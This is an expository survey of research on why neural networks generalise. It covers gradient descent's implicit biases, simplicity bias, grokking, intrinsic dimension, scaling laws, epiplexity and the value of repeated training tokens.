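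A similar result holds for classification. In 2018, Daniel Soudry and colleagues studied linear classifiers trained with the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), on data that some linear classifier separates perfectly. Once a classifier separates the data, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit. Their direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. An example's influence on each training step shrinks roughly as e^(−margin), so one with a margin of 20 has about 1/22,000 of the influence of one with a margin of 10. The nearest examples therefore eventually determine the direction. Convergence is very slow, and the boundary can keep improving long after training error reaches zero.

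Other algorithms and architectures can select different solutions. Zhang and Louis give the example of diagonal linear networks, a simple model that multiplies weights together, in which changing the training dynamics changes which norm training keeps small.

### Simple patterns first

Gradient descent also learns some patterns faster than others. In a direction where the loss has curvature h, the share of the final coefficient that it has learned after t steps from zero is

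1 − (1 − ηh)^t

For the Legendre polynomials from the previous section, with plenty of data and half the mean squared error as the loss, the curvature for degree k is about 1/(2k + 1). With a learning rate of 1, gradient descent learns 87 percent of the degree-1 coefficient in five steps but only 22 percent of the degree-10 coefficient, which takes 50 steps to reach 91 percent. Lavie and colleagues describe gradient descent as, in effect, fitting the low-degree part first and using higher degrees only for what is left over.

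Dimitris Kalimeris and colleagues found a similar order in real networks in 2019. In the first epochs, a linear classifier could account for almost all of a network's improvement. The network then learned more complex functions but retained what the linear classifier had captured, even when trained to zero error.

Early stopping ends training before the network fits the patterns it learns slowly, which keeps its effective complexity low. Kubo and colleagues' largest network fitted the wrong labels only after the first 100 epochs, so stopping then would have avoided most of the damage. But early stopping also misses any real patterns that the network learns slowly.

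### Weight decay, dropout, batch size and learning rate

**Weight decay** adds ½α‖β‖² to the loss, which shrinks each coefficient to h/(h + α) of its unpenalised value. With α = 0.05, the polynomial model keeps 87 percent of the degree-1 coefficient and 49 percent of the degree-10 coefficient, however long training lasts. In one of Zhou and Landsittel's small networks, increasing weight decay tenfold cut the generalised degrees of freedom by more than 80 percent.

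**Dropout** has an effect similar to weight decay. If a linear model randomly drops each input with probability q and divides the remaining inputs by 1 − q, its average squared error on an example is

(y − w·x)² + [q/(1 − q)] × (w₁²x₁² + w₂²x₂² + …)

The weight decay term penalises heavy reliance on any single input, which favours functions that spread their weight over many inputs. This does not necessarily prevent memorisation, since Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet network still fitted most of the random labels when trained with both dropout and weight decay.

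**Batch size** determines how noisy each training step is. In Novak and colleagues' experiments, using full batches was associated with more sensitive functions and worse generalisation, but the noise from small batches doesn't always help. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, trained small image classifiers on up to 600 images, using either all the images or between 5 and 60 at each step. Full batches gave higher average test accuracy in 16 of 18 comparisons, although many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

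**Learning rate** limits which minima training can settle in. With learning rate η and curvature h, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. Training therefore cannot settle where the curvature exceeds 2/η, so a high rate excludes the sharpest minima. In 2023, Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues showed that high rates also lead networks to learn low-rank features, which vary in only a few independent directions. In Zhang and Louis's experiments, however, cutting Adam's learning rate greatly changed the path norm but hardly affected test error.

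### Random weights and simple functions

Researchers disagree about how much of the preference for simple functions comes from gradient descent. The preference may already exist in the architecture, if most weight settings that fit the data compute simple functions.

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) tested this with a network small enough to count the functions it computes. It had seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them. They sampled up to 10 billion random weight settings and recorded how often each function appeared.

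If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and a sample of this size would almost certainly contain no repeats. In fact, the fitted curve gives the most common function a probability of about 1 percent. All the common functions were simple by Lempel–Ziv complexity, which measures how many new patterns appear when a program reads the 128 outputs in order. This agrees with an upper bound from algorithmic information theory,

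P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where P(f) is the probability that random weights compute f, K(f) is an estimate of its Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b do not depend on f.

A correlation between the two biases does not prove that simplicity causes good generalisation. To test this, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, varied the strength of networks' preference for simple functions. Their networks had ten layers of tanh units, for which larger random weights make complex functions more likely. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. Networks with a weaker preference for simplicity did much worse when the target function was simple, but all the networks did badly when it was very complex.

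The preference for simple functions has to be very strong to outweigh the greater number of complex ones, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8K), functions of complexity 100 are together about 1,000 times as likely as those of complexity 50. In the networks with the largest random weights, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions dominated because there were so many more of them.

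The size of the starting weights affects both how gradient descent proceeds and how likely random weights are to produce each function, so this experiment could not separate the two effects. Mingard and colleagues therefore predicted which functions training would find, using only the random-weight probabilities and how well functions of each complexity fitted the data. The predictions matched the main trends in the trained networks for both small and large starting weights. Larger starting weights also increased test error on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but those systems were too big for the same calculation.

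In an earlier comparison across more architectures and datasets, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard (2020) found that the probability of stochastic gradient descent reaching a given function correlated closely with the probability of getting that function by randomly sampling weights that fit the data. However, Mingard estimated the second probability with a Gaussian-process approximation, which is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

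### Guessing weights until they fit

A more direct test is to find weights without gradient descent. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) did this by drawing random weights repeatedly until a network classified every training image correctly, a method it calls guess and check. The paper proposed the volume hypothesis, which states that among weight settings that fit the data, those that generalise well occupy a much larger volume than those that do not.

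Chiang and colleagues used LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 parameters and between 2 and 32 training images from two categories of MNIST or CIFAR-10. The network could fit the training images while misclassifying all 10,000 test images, so bad solutions existed. Yet networks with randomly guessed weights were about as accurate as trained ones with a similar loss, adjusted for the size of the weights. Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that gradient descent would do much better without matching by loss, because most guessed networks have a higher loss.

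The samples were tiny because guessing becomes impractical as they grow. A random function labels 16 images correctly once in 65,536 attempts, and 32 images once in 4.3 billion. Random networks do better than that on real images, but the number of attempts needed still rises steeply. For larger samples, Chiang and colleagues used search methods that work without gradients, and again found similar accuracy. This result doesn't directly support the volume hypothesis, since a search method can have its own bias.

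Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a problem with the starting weights in Chiang and colleagues' comparison, which were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. These weights make the outputs so large that the loss is almost zero once the network classifies the training examples correctly, and training practically stops with the decision boundary still close to the examples. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks to tell zeros from sevens using 16 images. With the original starting weights, gradient descent reached an average test accuracy of 83.6 percent, compared with 82.8 percent for guessing. With standard, smaller starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3 percent. Guessing did not improve, because rescaling a layer of this network doesn't change its predicted classes.

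Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the networks. Extra width helped gradient descent but made little difference to guessing, so they attribute its benefit to the optimiser. Extra depth made both methods worse, which suggests that the architecture is the cause.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) studies matrix factorisation, in which a product of weight matrices has to reconstruct an unknown low-rank matrix from a few measurements. It compares gradient descent with guessing, which means drawing random weights until they fit the measurements. The paper proves that as width grows, guessing becomes no better than ignoring the data, while gradient descent still succeeds in some such cases. Guessing fails because a product of very wide random matrices behaves like a matrix of independent random numbers, so fitting the measured part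 gives no information about the rest. With greater depth, however, guessing becomes perfect in the linear version of the problem, because one direction tends to dominate a product of many random matrices, which makes the product close to low rank.

### More training images

*High-Entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2026) supported the volume hypothesis with much larger training sets. In many of its tests, typical weight settings with low training loss generalised at least as well as those found by carefully tuned gradient descent. Pakman and colleagues suspected that training set size explained the disagreement, and tested intermediate sizes.

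Their networks had between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. Pure guessing would have taken far too long, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from physics, to estimate g, the number of weight settings with each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm flips a few weights at a time and moves to the new setting with probability

min(1, g_old / g_new)

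where g_old and g_new are the current estimates for the old and new combinations. Each visit raises the estimate for that combination, which discourages further visits. Once the algorithm visits all the combinations about equally often, the estimates are proportional to the true numbers. The longest run took 645 hours.

For the smallest network, the table compares the average test accuracy from full-batch gradient descent with the most common test accuracy among random weight settings that fit every training image. The error ratio is the test error of the random weights divided by that of gradient descent.

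| Dataset and training images | Random weights that fit | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| FashionMNIST, 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| FashionMNIST, 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| FashionMNIST, 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

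Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture's bias matters more as data increase. The shrinking accuracy gap supports this, but the gap would shrink somewhat anyway because both accuracies are rising towards 100 percent. On MNIST, the error ratio grew, so gradient descent's relative advantage increased. On FashionMNIST, both the accuracy gap and the error ratio support their conclusion. They also caution that networks with two-valued weights differ from ordinary ones.

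The two sides partly answer different questions. Mingard and colleagues ask mainly why such flexible networks generalise at all, and accept that gradient descent may add useful biases, particularly through feature learning. In Peleg and Hein's experiment, networks found by guessing weights were far more accurate than the 50 percent expected by chance, and gradient descent removed about four-fifths of the remaining errors. The architecture's preference for simple functions can therefore explain much, but not all, of the success of small networks. It is unknown whether the same division holds for large modern networks, because nobody can sample their weights in this way.

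### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but generalises only much later, so the function it computes changes while training accuracy stays the same. Alethea Power and colleagues described the effect in 2022 in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic.

Song and Ye studied two-layer transformers on division modulo a prime p, in which numbers wrap around after reaching p. Modulo 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. Song and Ye trained the models on a random half of the p(p − 1) possible problems and tested them on the other half.

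A network can memorise the answers or learn the rule. For p = 113, the training set has 6,328 answers. Each is one of 115 possible tokens and takes about 6.8 bits to store, so memorising them all takes about 43,000 bits. The rule can be written as a short program, so switching from memorising to the rule should shorten the network's description considerably. The complexity estimate of Bakhtiarifard and colleagues, which stayed high until test loss fell, is consistent with this account.

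Weight decay, which penalises large weights, is one explanation for the switch from memorisation to a general rule. Vikrant Varma and colleagues argued in 2023 that a network can give equally confident answers with smaller weights by using the rule than by memorising. Weight decay therefore keeps pushing the network towards the rule after it has fitted every training example.

Song and Ye asked how large a model must be to grok, and found that enough capacity to memorise the training set is not enough. At the 0.785 bits per parameter they measured, memorising the set takes about 55,000 parameters for p = 113, but many models above this size learned the rule without memorising first. They therefore compared each model's generalisation time with its memorisation time. The generalisation time is the number of epochs a model needs to reach 99 percent accuracy on the test problems. The memorisation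 time is the number it needs to fit an equally large set of random answers.

The memorisation time depended almost entirely on the share f of the model's capacity that the answers would fill:

memorisation time ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.11f) epochs

A model takes about 3,100 epochs to memorise data that fills half its capacity, and about 37 when the data fills a tenth. As models grow, memorisation speeds up more than generalisation does. The smallest models therefore learn neither the answers nor the rule, medium-sized ones learn the rule straight away, and large ones memorise the answers first and learn the rule later, which is called grokking. Across different primes, the model size at which memorisation and generalisation took equally long correlated with the size at which grokking began in all ten runs, though the two sizes differed systematically.

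Song and Ye fitted formulas for both times on primes up to 139. The formulas predicted that no model size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. At 197 and 199, every model size they tested had at least one run out of ten without a delay, though grokking could still occur in the other runs. A model may also memorise part of the data while it learns the rule, so the measured generalisation time does not isolate how long the model takes to learn the rule.

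## How the complexity of the data matters

The same model can be too complex for one dataset and too simple for another. If ten noisy points come from a straight line, a cubic fits some of the noise and usually predicts worse than a line. If ten exact points come from a degree-9 polynomial, a cubic cannot fit them all, while the degree-9 curve through all ten recovers the true function. Some complexity measures depend directly on the inputs. Allerbo and Schön proved that the feature-similarity complexity of a fixed polynomial model rises with the number of inputs d and with their variance. For a linear model with widely spread, normally distributed inputs, this complexity approaches 1 − 1/d, which is 0.5 for two inputs and 0.99 for 100.

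A dataset can be hard to learn because its inputs vary in many ways, because the rule linking inputs to labels is hard to find, or because it contains noise. It can have one of these difficulties without the others. Photographs labelled by their average brightness have complicated inputs but an easy rule, while single numbers labelled by coin tosses have simple inputs and labels that are pure noise. A measure computed only from the trained weights can fail to reflect such differences. For example, the standard PAC-Bayes measure gave nearly the same curve for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

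### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of variables needed to describe how it varies. A video of an ornament rotating on a turntable has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because although thousands of pixels change, the ornament's angle determines them all.

Distances between neighbouring data points give an estimate. In d-dimensional data, the number of points within a short distance r of a given point grows as r^d, so in high dimensions the nearest neighbours are all about equally far away. The second-nearest neighbour is typically 2.7 times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only 1.05 times as far in 20. If T_j(x) is the distance from x to its jth nearest neighbour, the estimate is

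d ≈ 1 / average of ln( T_k(x) / T_j(x) )

where the average is over all data points x and all j from 1 to k − 1. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied this method to common image datasets:

| Dataset | Values per image | Estimate, k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 | 11 | 13 |
| SVHN | 3,072 | 9 | 14 | 19 |
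| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 11 | 18 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 | 21 | 26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 | 38 | 43 |

These datasets rank in the same order for every k, but the estimated dimensions are uncertain. Pope and colleagues tested the method on dog pictures from an image generator with 128 inputs, controlling how many of the inputs varied. With 10,000 pictures, the estimates lay between 20 and 32 whether 64 or 128 inputs varied. The number of varying inputs is only an upper limit on the true dimension, but the similar estimates suggest that the method underestimates high dimensions, so ImageNet's true dimension may be well above 43. Other estimators give CIFAR-10 a dimension anywhere from 7 to 96.

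To test whether dimension affects learning, Pope and colleagues trained the same network, ResNet-18, to tell apart generated pictures of two dog breeds. When more of the generator's inputs varied, the network needed more training pictures to reach a given test error. Resizing the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels across made hardly any difference. On real datasets, the number of examples needed also broadly increased with the estimated dimension. But CIFAR-100 was harder than CIFAR-10 despite its lower estimated dimension, probably because it has ten times as many categories and a tenth as many examples of each. The best accuracy at the time was 93.5 percent on CIFAR-100 and 99.4 percent on CIFAR-10.

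Noise in the inputs raises their intrinsic dimension. When Pope and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, the estimated dimension rose to between 136 and 197 at the highest setting, and networks generally needed more examples. Wrong labels don't change the dimension of the inputs, but they give the network something else to memorise and raise the error peak in double descent.

### Dimension and scaling exponents

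Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, used intrinsic dimension to explain why loss falls as a power of the number of parameters N. Suppose a ReLU network uses its parameters to cut a d-dimensional cube into about N small cubes of side s, and fits a linear function in each. Then N = s^(−d), so s = N^(−1/d). A linear piece misses a smooth function by an amount proportional to s², which makes the squared error proportional to s⁴:

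loss ∝ N^(−4/d), so the scaling exponent α is about 4/d

In Sharma and Kaplan's model, a network divides the data into linear regions. Halving the width of these regions cuts the loss by a factor of 16 but takes 2^d times as many parameters, where d is the intrinsic dimension of the data. Doubling the number of parameters therefore halves the loss if d is 4, but cuts it by only 13 percent if d is 20. Sharma and Kaplan count parameters rather than regions because a deep network cannot set all its regions independently.

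Sharma and Kaplan (2020) tested the formula α ≈ 4/d, where d is the intrinsic dimension of the data and the test loss falls as N^(−α) as the number of parameters N grows. They trained networks of different sizes to imitate random teacher networks with 2 to 19 inputs. They measured the dimension in the last hidden layer, because the theory concerns only the features that matter for the task, and found that it was close to 4/α. Small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 also agreed with the formula.

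The formula gives a lower limit on α, because the loss can fall faster if the function has a simple structure. Sharma and Kaplan added the outputs of three teachers, each with three separate inputs. The measured dimension was about 9, but the loss fell about as fast as for a single three-input teacher, because a network can learn the three parts separately. GPT-2 was also an exception, as its α of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but they measured more than 90. Within a single passage of text they measured only about 7, so a single dimension may not describe text.

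*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) adds that the dimension of the data matters only in some circumstances. When there are far more data than parameters, the gap between the loss and its limit shrinks in inverse proportion to the amount of data (an exponent of 1), whatever the dimension. The same is true of width when a network is already very wide for its data.

Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, proved bounds for transformers under weaker smoothness assumptions. The bounds predict exponents of 2/(2 + d) for the number of examples and 2/d for the number of parameters. For web text, they estimated the dimension d to be about 16, which predicts a data exponent of 0.11. They trained models with 125 million parameters on web text, database code and simple stories, and the predictions were within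 0.02 of the measured exponents. This is only a mild test, because all three measured exponents were between 0.10 and 0.15.

The predictions for model size were less accurate, partly because the measured exponent depends on more than the text. Two well-known studies of language models found exponents of 0.076 and, later, about 0.34. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calculates the dimension as 2 divided by the exponent, which gives 26.3 for the first study and about 5.7 for the second. It attributes the difference to the earlier study's use of too little data to train large models.

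*Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) offers an alternative to the explanation based on intrinsic dimension. It derives the scaling exponent from the variances of the data along their principal directions. The more slowly these variances fall off, the smaller the exponent.

### Scaling laws and the statistics of text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the data exponent from how far back in a text a model can usefully look. Suppose the correlation between tokens n places apart weakens as n^(−β). In a training set of P tokens, chance correlations have a size of about 1/√P, so a model can detect real ones only up to a distance n* that grows as P^(1/(2β)). Suppose also that, given the previous n tokens, the remaining uncertainty about the next token approaches its limit as n^(−γ). Then

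loss above its limit ∝ (n*)^(−γ) ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

Cagnetta and colleagues measured a γ of 0.325 for TinyStories, a set of simple generated stories, and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. The predicted exponents closely matched those of transformers trained from scratch on the same texts. The formula has no constants fitted to the curve of loss against data, although estimating γ requires a trained model. It assumes that the model quickly learns to use everything within the distance n*, an assumption they expect to fail for shallow networks.

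A much cruder statistic is how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. In *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws*, Pandey (2024) trained models with 4 million to 1.4 billion parameters on datasets generated from artificial grammars of increasing complexity. The program gzip reduced data from the simplest grammar in the fits to 12 percent of their original size, and data from the most complex one to 60 percent. From the simplest grammar to the most complex, the fitted exponent for parameters fell from 1.05 to 0.56, and the exponent for data fell from 1.31 to 0.14.

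These exponents determine how best to divide additional computation between parameters and data. According to the fits, the best use of ten times as much computation is about 3.6 times as many parameters and 2.8 times as much data for the simplest grammar, but 1.6 times as many parameters and 6.3 times as much data for the most complex. The exact figures are unreliable, because four of the five fits gave a negative value for the loss that remains after unlimited scaling, which is impossible for this kind of loss. Pandey also notes that the experiments don't establish the effect for real text.

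Real code compresses better than ordinary prose, so Pandey expects larger models to be more worthwhile for code. A comparison of 80 language models in *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) is consistent with this. Doubling the number of parameters cut the removable part of the compressed size by about 20 percent for code and 10 percent for English fiction. However, the models also differed in other ways, and size explained 72 to 90 percent of the variation, depending on the type of text.

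### Linear rules and parity

A rule can have a short description and still be hard to find. For inputs of 50 bits, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, a linear rule is a weighted sum, y = w₁x₁ + … + w₅₀x₅₀. A parity rule multiplies k chosen bits together, so y depends only on whether the number of −1s among them is even or odd. If k is 10, there are about 10 billion possible sets of bits, and 34 bits are enough to specify one. The linear rule's 50 weights take 400 bits at eight bits each, so the parity rule has the shorter description.

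Gradient descent can find the linear rule in one step. If the weights start at zero and the loss is half the mean squared error, the first step moves weight i in proportion to the average of yxᵢ, which is wᵢ, so a learning rate of 1 gives the right answer with enough data. Under the parity rule, the average of yxᵢ is zero for every bit. The average of y multiplied by any product of bits is also zero unless the product contains exactly the right ten, so a guess with nine of them looks no better than any other wrong guess.

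A deep network can express the parity rule, but its gradient contains almost no information about which bits to use. The labels affect the gradient only through averages of y × g(x), where y is the label and g is the derivative of the network's output with respect to a weight. Different parity functions are uncorrelated, so the squares of g's correlations with all 10 billion of them sum to at most 1. For a typical parity rule, the correlation is therefore no more than about 1/100,000. Chance correlations in a sample of m examples are about 1/√m, so it takes around 10 billion examples to detect the correlation. Parity on two bits is far easier to learn because there are only 1,225 possible pairs.

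A different algorithm needs only slightly more than 50 examples if every label is correct. It treats each example as a linear equation, in arithmetic modulo 2, for the unknown set of bits, and solves the equations to find the rule. It must store about d² bits for inputs of d bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 theorem by Ran Raz that a learner with substantially less memory needs exponentially many random examples if the set may have any size.

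### Entropy and epiplexity

Entropy is the average number of bits needed to record data from a known source. It is a poor measure of how much a model can learn from data, because random data have the most entropy and contain no pattern to learn. A million tosses of a fair coin take a million bits to record, but no amount of training makes the next toss more predictable. The gzip ratio has the same weakness.

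Finzi and colleagues separate structure from randomness with a two-part code. The first part is a program P that assigns probabilities to the data X, and the second part is the data, encoded using those probabilities. The observer has limited computing power, so only programs that run within a time limit T are allowed. The best program, P*, minimises

|P| + average of log₂(1/P(X))

where |P| is the length of the program in bits. The two parts of the shortest code give the two measures:

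- **Epiplexity**, S_T(X) = |P*|, is the amount of structure that the observer can extract.
- **Time-bounded entropy**, H_T(X) = average of log₂(1/P*(X)), is the part that remains unpredictable.

A million coin tosses have an entropy of about a million bits and almost no epiplexity. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has very little of either. The time limit matters for pseudorandom generators, which expand a short random seed into a long string. The seed and generator together are a short description of the string, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low. But if the generator is secure, no fast program can distinguish the string from coin tosses, so its time-bounded entropy is almost as high as that of coin tosses and its epiplexity is close to zero.

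Cellular automata show how equally short programs can produce very different data. Finzi and colleagues used a row of 64 cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps from the starting row:

| Rule | What happens | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
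| 15 | Each cell becomes the opposite of its left neighbour, so after 48 steps the pattern has only shifted | Low | Low |
| 30 | The result looks random, and training makes no progress | High | Low |
| 54 | Complex patterns move and collide, and the loss falls slowly throughout training | Medium | High |

An observer with enough time could run any of the three rules for 48 steps and predict the result perfectly.

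Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues consider only trained neural networks. They measure a network's description length by prequential or requential coding and choose the model size and amount of training that give the shortest total code within a computing budget. They found the most epiplexity in web text, followed by chess games and then small images, using models of up to 160 million parameters and a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. The images contained the most information in total, but more than 99 percent of it was random, such as the exact values of individual pixels. Qiu and colleagues also report more learnable structure in text than in images.

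A model can also overfit by learning the random part of its training data. *Know Your Limits* (2025) proves that a language model generalises worse if training pushes its loss below the entropy of the training data.

The estimates depend on the model, the coding method and the budget. Prequential coding usually gives an epiplexity several times higher than requential coding, although the two mostly rank datasets in the same order. Parity shows how much the model can matter. A short, fast program computes any given parity rule, so by the definition the labels have almost no entropy once the inputs are known. But if the estimate is based on a network that fails to learn the rule, the estimated entropy would be as high as if the labels were random.

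A larger budget usually raises epiplexity and lowers entropy, because the model can extract more structure, but rule 54 is an exception. As the budget grew, networks that directly predicted the final row learned more about the moving patterns. Above a certain budget, a network that worked out the intermediate rows gave a shorter total code, and epiplexity fell abruptly. Finzi and colleagues think this network had probably learned to apply the simple rule step by step.

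The order of the data matters too. When the data gave each chess game's final position before its moves, both epiplexity and entropy were higher than when the moves came first. After further training, models that had seen the position first were better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles. A model can learn a lot from data with high epiplexity, but what it learns may be irrelevant to a particular task.

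## When large language models overfit

When a language model makes a single pass through its training text, every batch is new. The training software computes the loss on each batch before updating the weights, so this loss is an unbiased estimate of the test loss at that moment if the training and test texts come from the same source. A gap between training and test loss can appear only on text the model has already trained on, and it stays small because the text contains far more information than the roughly 3.6 bits per parameter that a model can memorise.

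### Compute-optimal training

In a single pass, the main danger is underfitting, because the model may be too small or may have read too little. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues put both costs into one formula, the Chinchilla scaling law. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, state it as

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the cost of a model that is too small, and the third is the cost of too little data.

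Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a larger model reads less text. Raising N by 1 percent and lowering D by 1 percent cuts the second term by about α percent and raises the third by about β percent. At the best split the two changes cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

If α and β are equal, this condition fixes the ratio D/N, and both N and D grow with the square root of C. The usual rule is about 20 tokens per parameter, although the ratio varies between studies. By this rule, a model with 1 billion parameters needs 20 billion tokens and 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. With 100 times as much computation, the best choice is 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. Developers often train on far more text than this, up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model takes less computation to run.

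### Why larger models learn rare tasks

The scaling law gives the total loss but does not show which parts of the text a larger model predicts better. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trace part of the improvement to rare tasks. They first studied a mixture of linear regression tasks, each with features of different strengths. A feature's utility is its strength multiplied by the frequency of its task. A network with N hidden units gets the lowest loss by keeping the N features with the highest utility.

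Suppose a common task makes up 95 percent of the examples and a rare one 5 percent, and the strengths of the features in both tasks fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The first four features of the common task have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06. The best feature of the rare task has a utility of 0.05. A network with four units therefore learns nothing about the rare task, however many examples it sees. A single unit could learn the rare task's best feature if the network trained on that task alone.

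This happens during training because gradients from different tasks interfere with each other. A rare example shifts the weights in a useful direction. In a small model, the common tasks still have large errors, and the updates that correct them undo the shift before the next rare example arrives. In a large model, the common tasks are almost solved and their updates are weak, so progress on the rare task accumulates.

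Huang and colleagues tested this by training OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens. They mixed small artificial tasks, such as comparing two tokens according to a hidden order, into ordinary text. Only the larger models learned the rarest tasks, and they also answered examples that were not in the training data. When the researchers presented the same number of examples in widely spaced groups, the models learned less. In a model with 20 million parameters, the updates from ordinary text overlapped with the direction the task needed (average cosine similarity 0.10), but in a model with 1 billion parameters the average was practically zero. Retaining individual examples for longer can therefore help a model find the general rule. Huang and colleagues regard this as one of several reasons why larger models do better, alongside greater expressive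 capacity and more efficient use of data.

### Repeating scarce text

Developers increasingly repeat their training data because the supply of text grows much more slowly than computing power. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by about 3 percent a year while the computation spent on training quadruples. Under the 20-token rule, four times as much computation calls for twice as much text. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) cites a projection that public text could run out as early as 2028.

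In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four epochs were nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text. For U unique tokens and R epochs, their formula gives

effective tokens = U × [ 1 + R* × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/R*)) ]

with a fitted R* of about 15.4. Four epochs are then worth about 3.7 epochs of fresh text, and no number of epochs is worth more than 16.4.

Under this formula, repeating data can stop helping but can never do harm. Kim and colleagues note that Muennighoff's team excluded most of the overfitted runs when fitting it. In practice, test loss eventually rises. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained transformers of one size on 10 to 100 million tokens of web text, and test loss reached its minimum after 9 to 14 epochs. Qiu and colleagues' generalisation bound started to rise after about one epoch, so it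 correctly indicated that test loss would rise but placed the rise too early.

Treating R* as a constant also leaves out the effect of dataset size. Yan and colleagues proved for a type of linear regression that K epochs on the same data are worth about as much as one epoch on K times as much fresh data, as long as K is much smaller than the logarithm of the number of examples. In language models trained on up to 200 billion repeated tokens, the useful number of epochs also grew with the logarithm of the dataset size.

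### What a repeated token is worth

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compares each repeated run with two single-epoch runs of the same model size. The first uses the same U unique tokens, and therefore less computation, to show how much the model gained from the extra epochs. The second uses D = RU fresh tokens and the same computation as the repeated run, to show how much the model lost by training on repeated text.

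From the first comparison they calculate the value of a repeated token:

η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

where U_eq is the number of fresh tokens that would give the same loss in one epoch. A value of 1 means that repeated tokens are as good as fresh ones. Take four epochs on 1 billion tokens. For a model with 59 million parameters η was 0.81, so the run was as good as one epoch on 3.4 billion fresh tokens. For a model with 1 billion parameters η was 0.59, equivalent to 2.8 billion.

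Their main experiment used models with 23 to 361 million parameters, 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter and up to 16 epochs of web text. A token's second appearance was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh token. Going from two to eight epochs reduced the average value from about 0.9 to zero or less at 5 tokens per parameter, but only to about 0.65 at 300.

The cost relative to fresh text followed a simple formula:

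extra loss ≈ 0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = (R − 1)N/U

The loss is in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode one byte of unseen text. N here counts all parameters, including those that turn tokens into vectors. The variable z is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter.

For example, a model with 1 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 5 billion tokens processes 20 training tokens per parameter. Then z is 3 × 1/5 = 0.6, and the extra loss is about 0.012 bits per byte. This agrees with Muennighoff and colleagues' finding that four epochs do little harm. If the same model were trained for 16 epochs on 1.25 billion tokens, the computation would be the same, but z would be 12 and the extra loss would be about 0.29 bits per byte, roughly 25 times as much.

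Chai and Xiong define the critical number of epochs as the point where repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones on average. It is approximately

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

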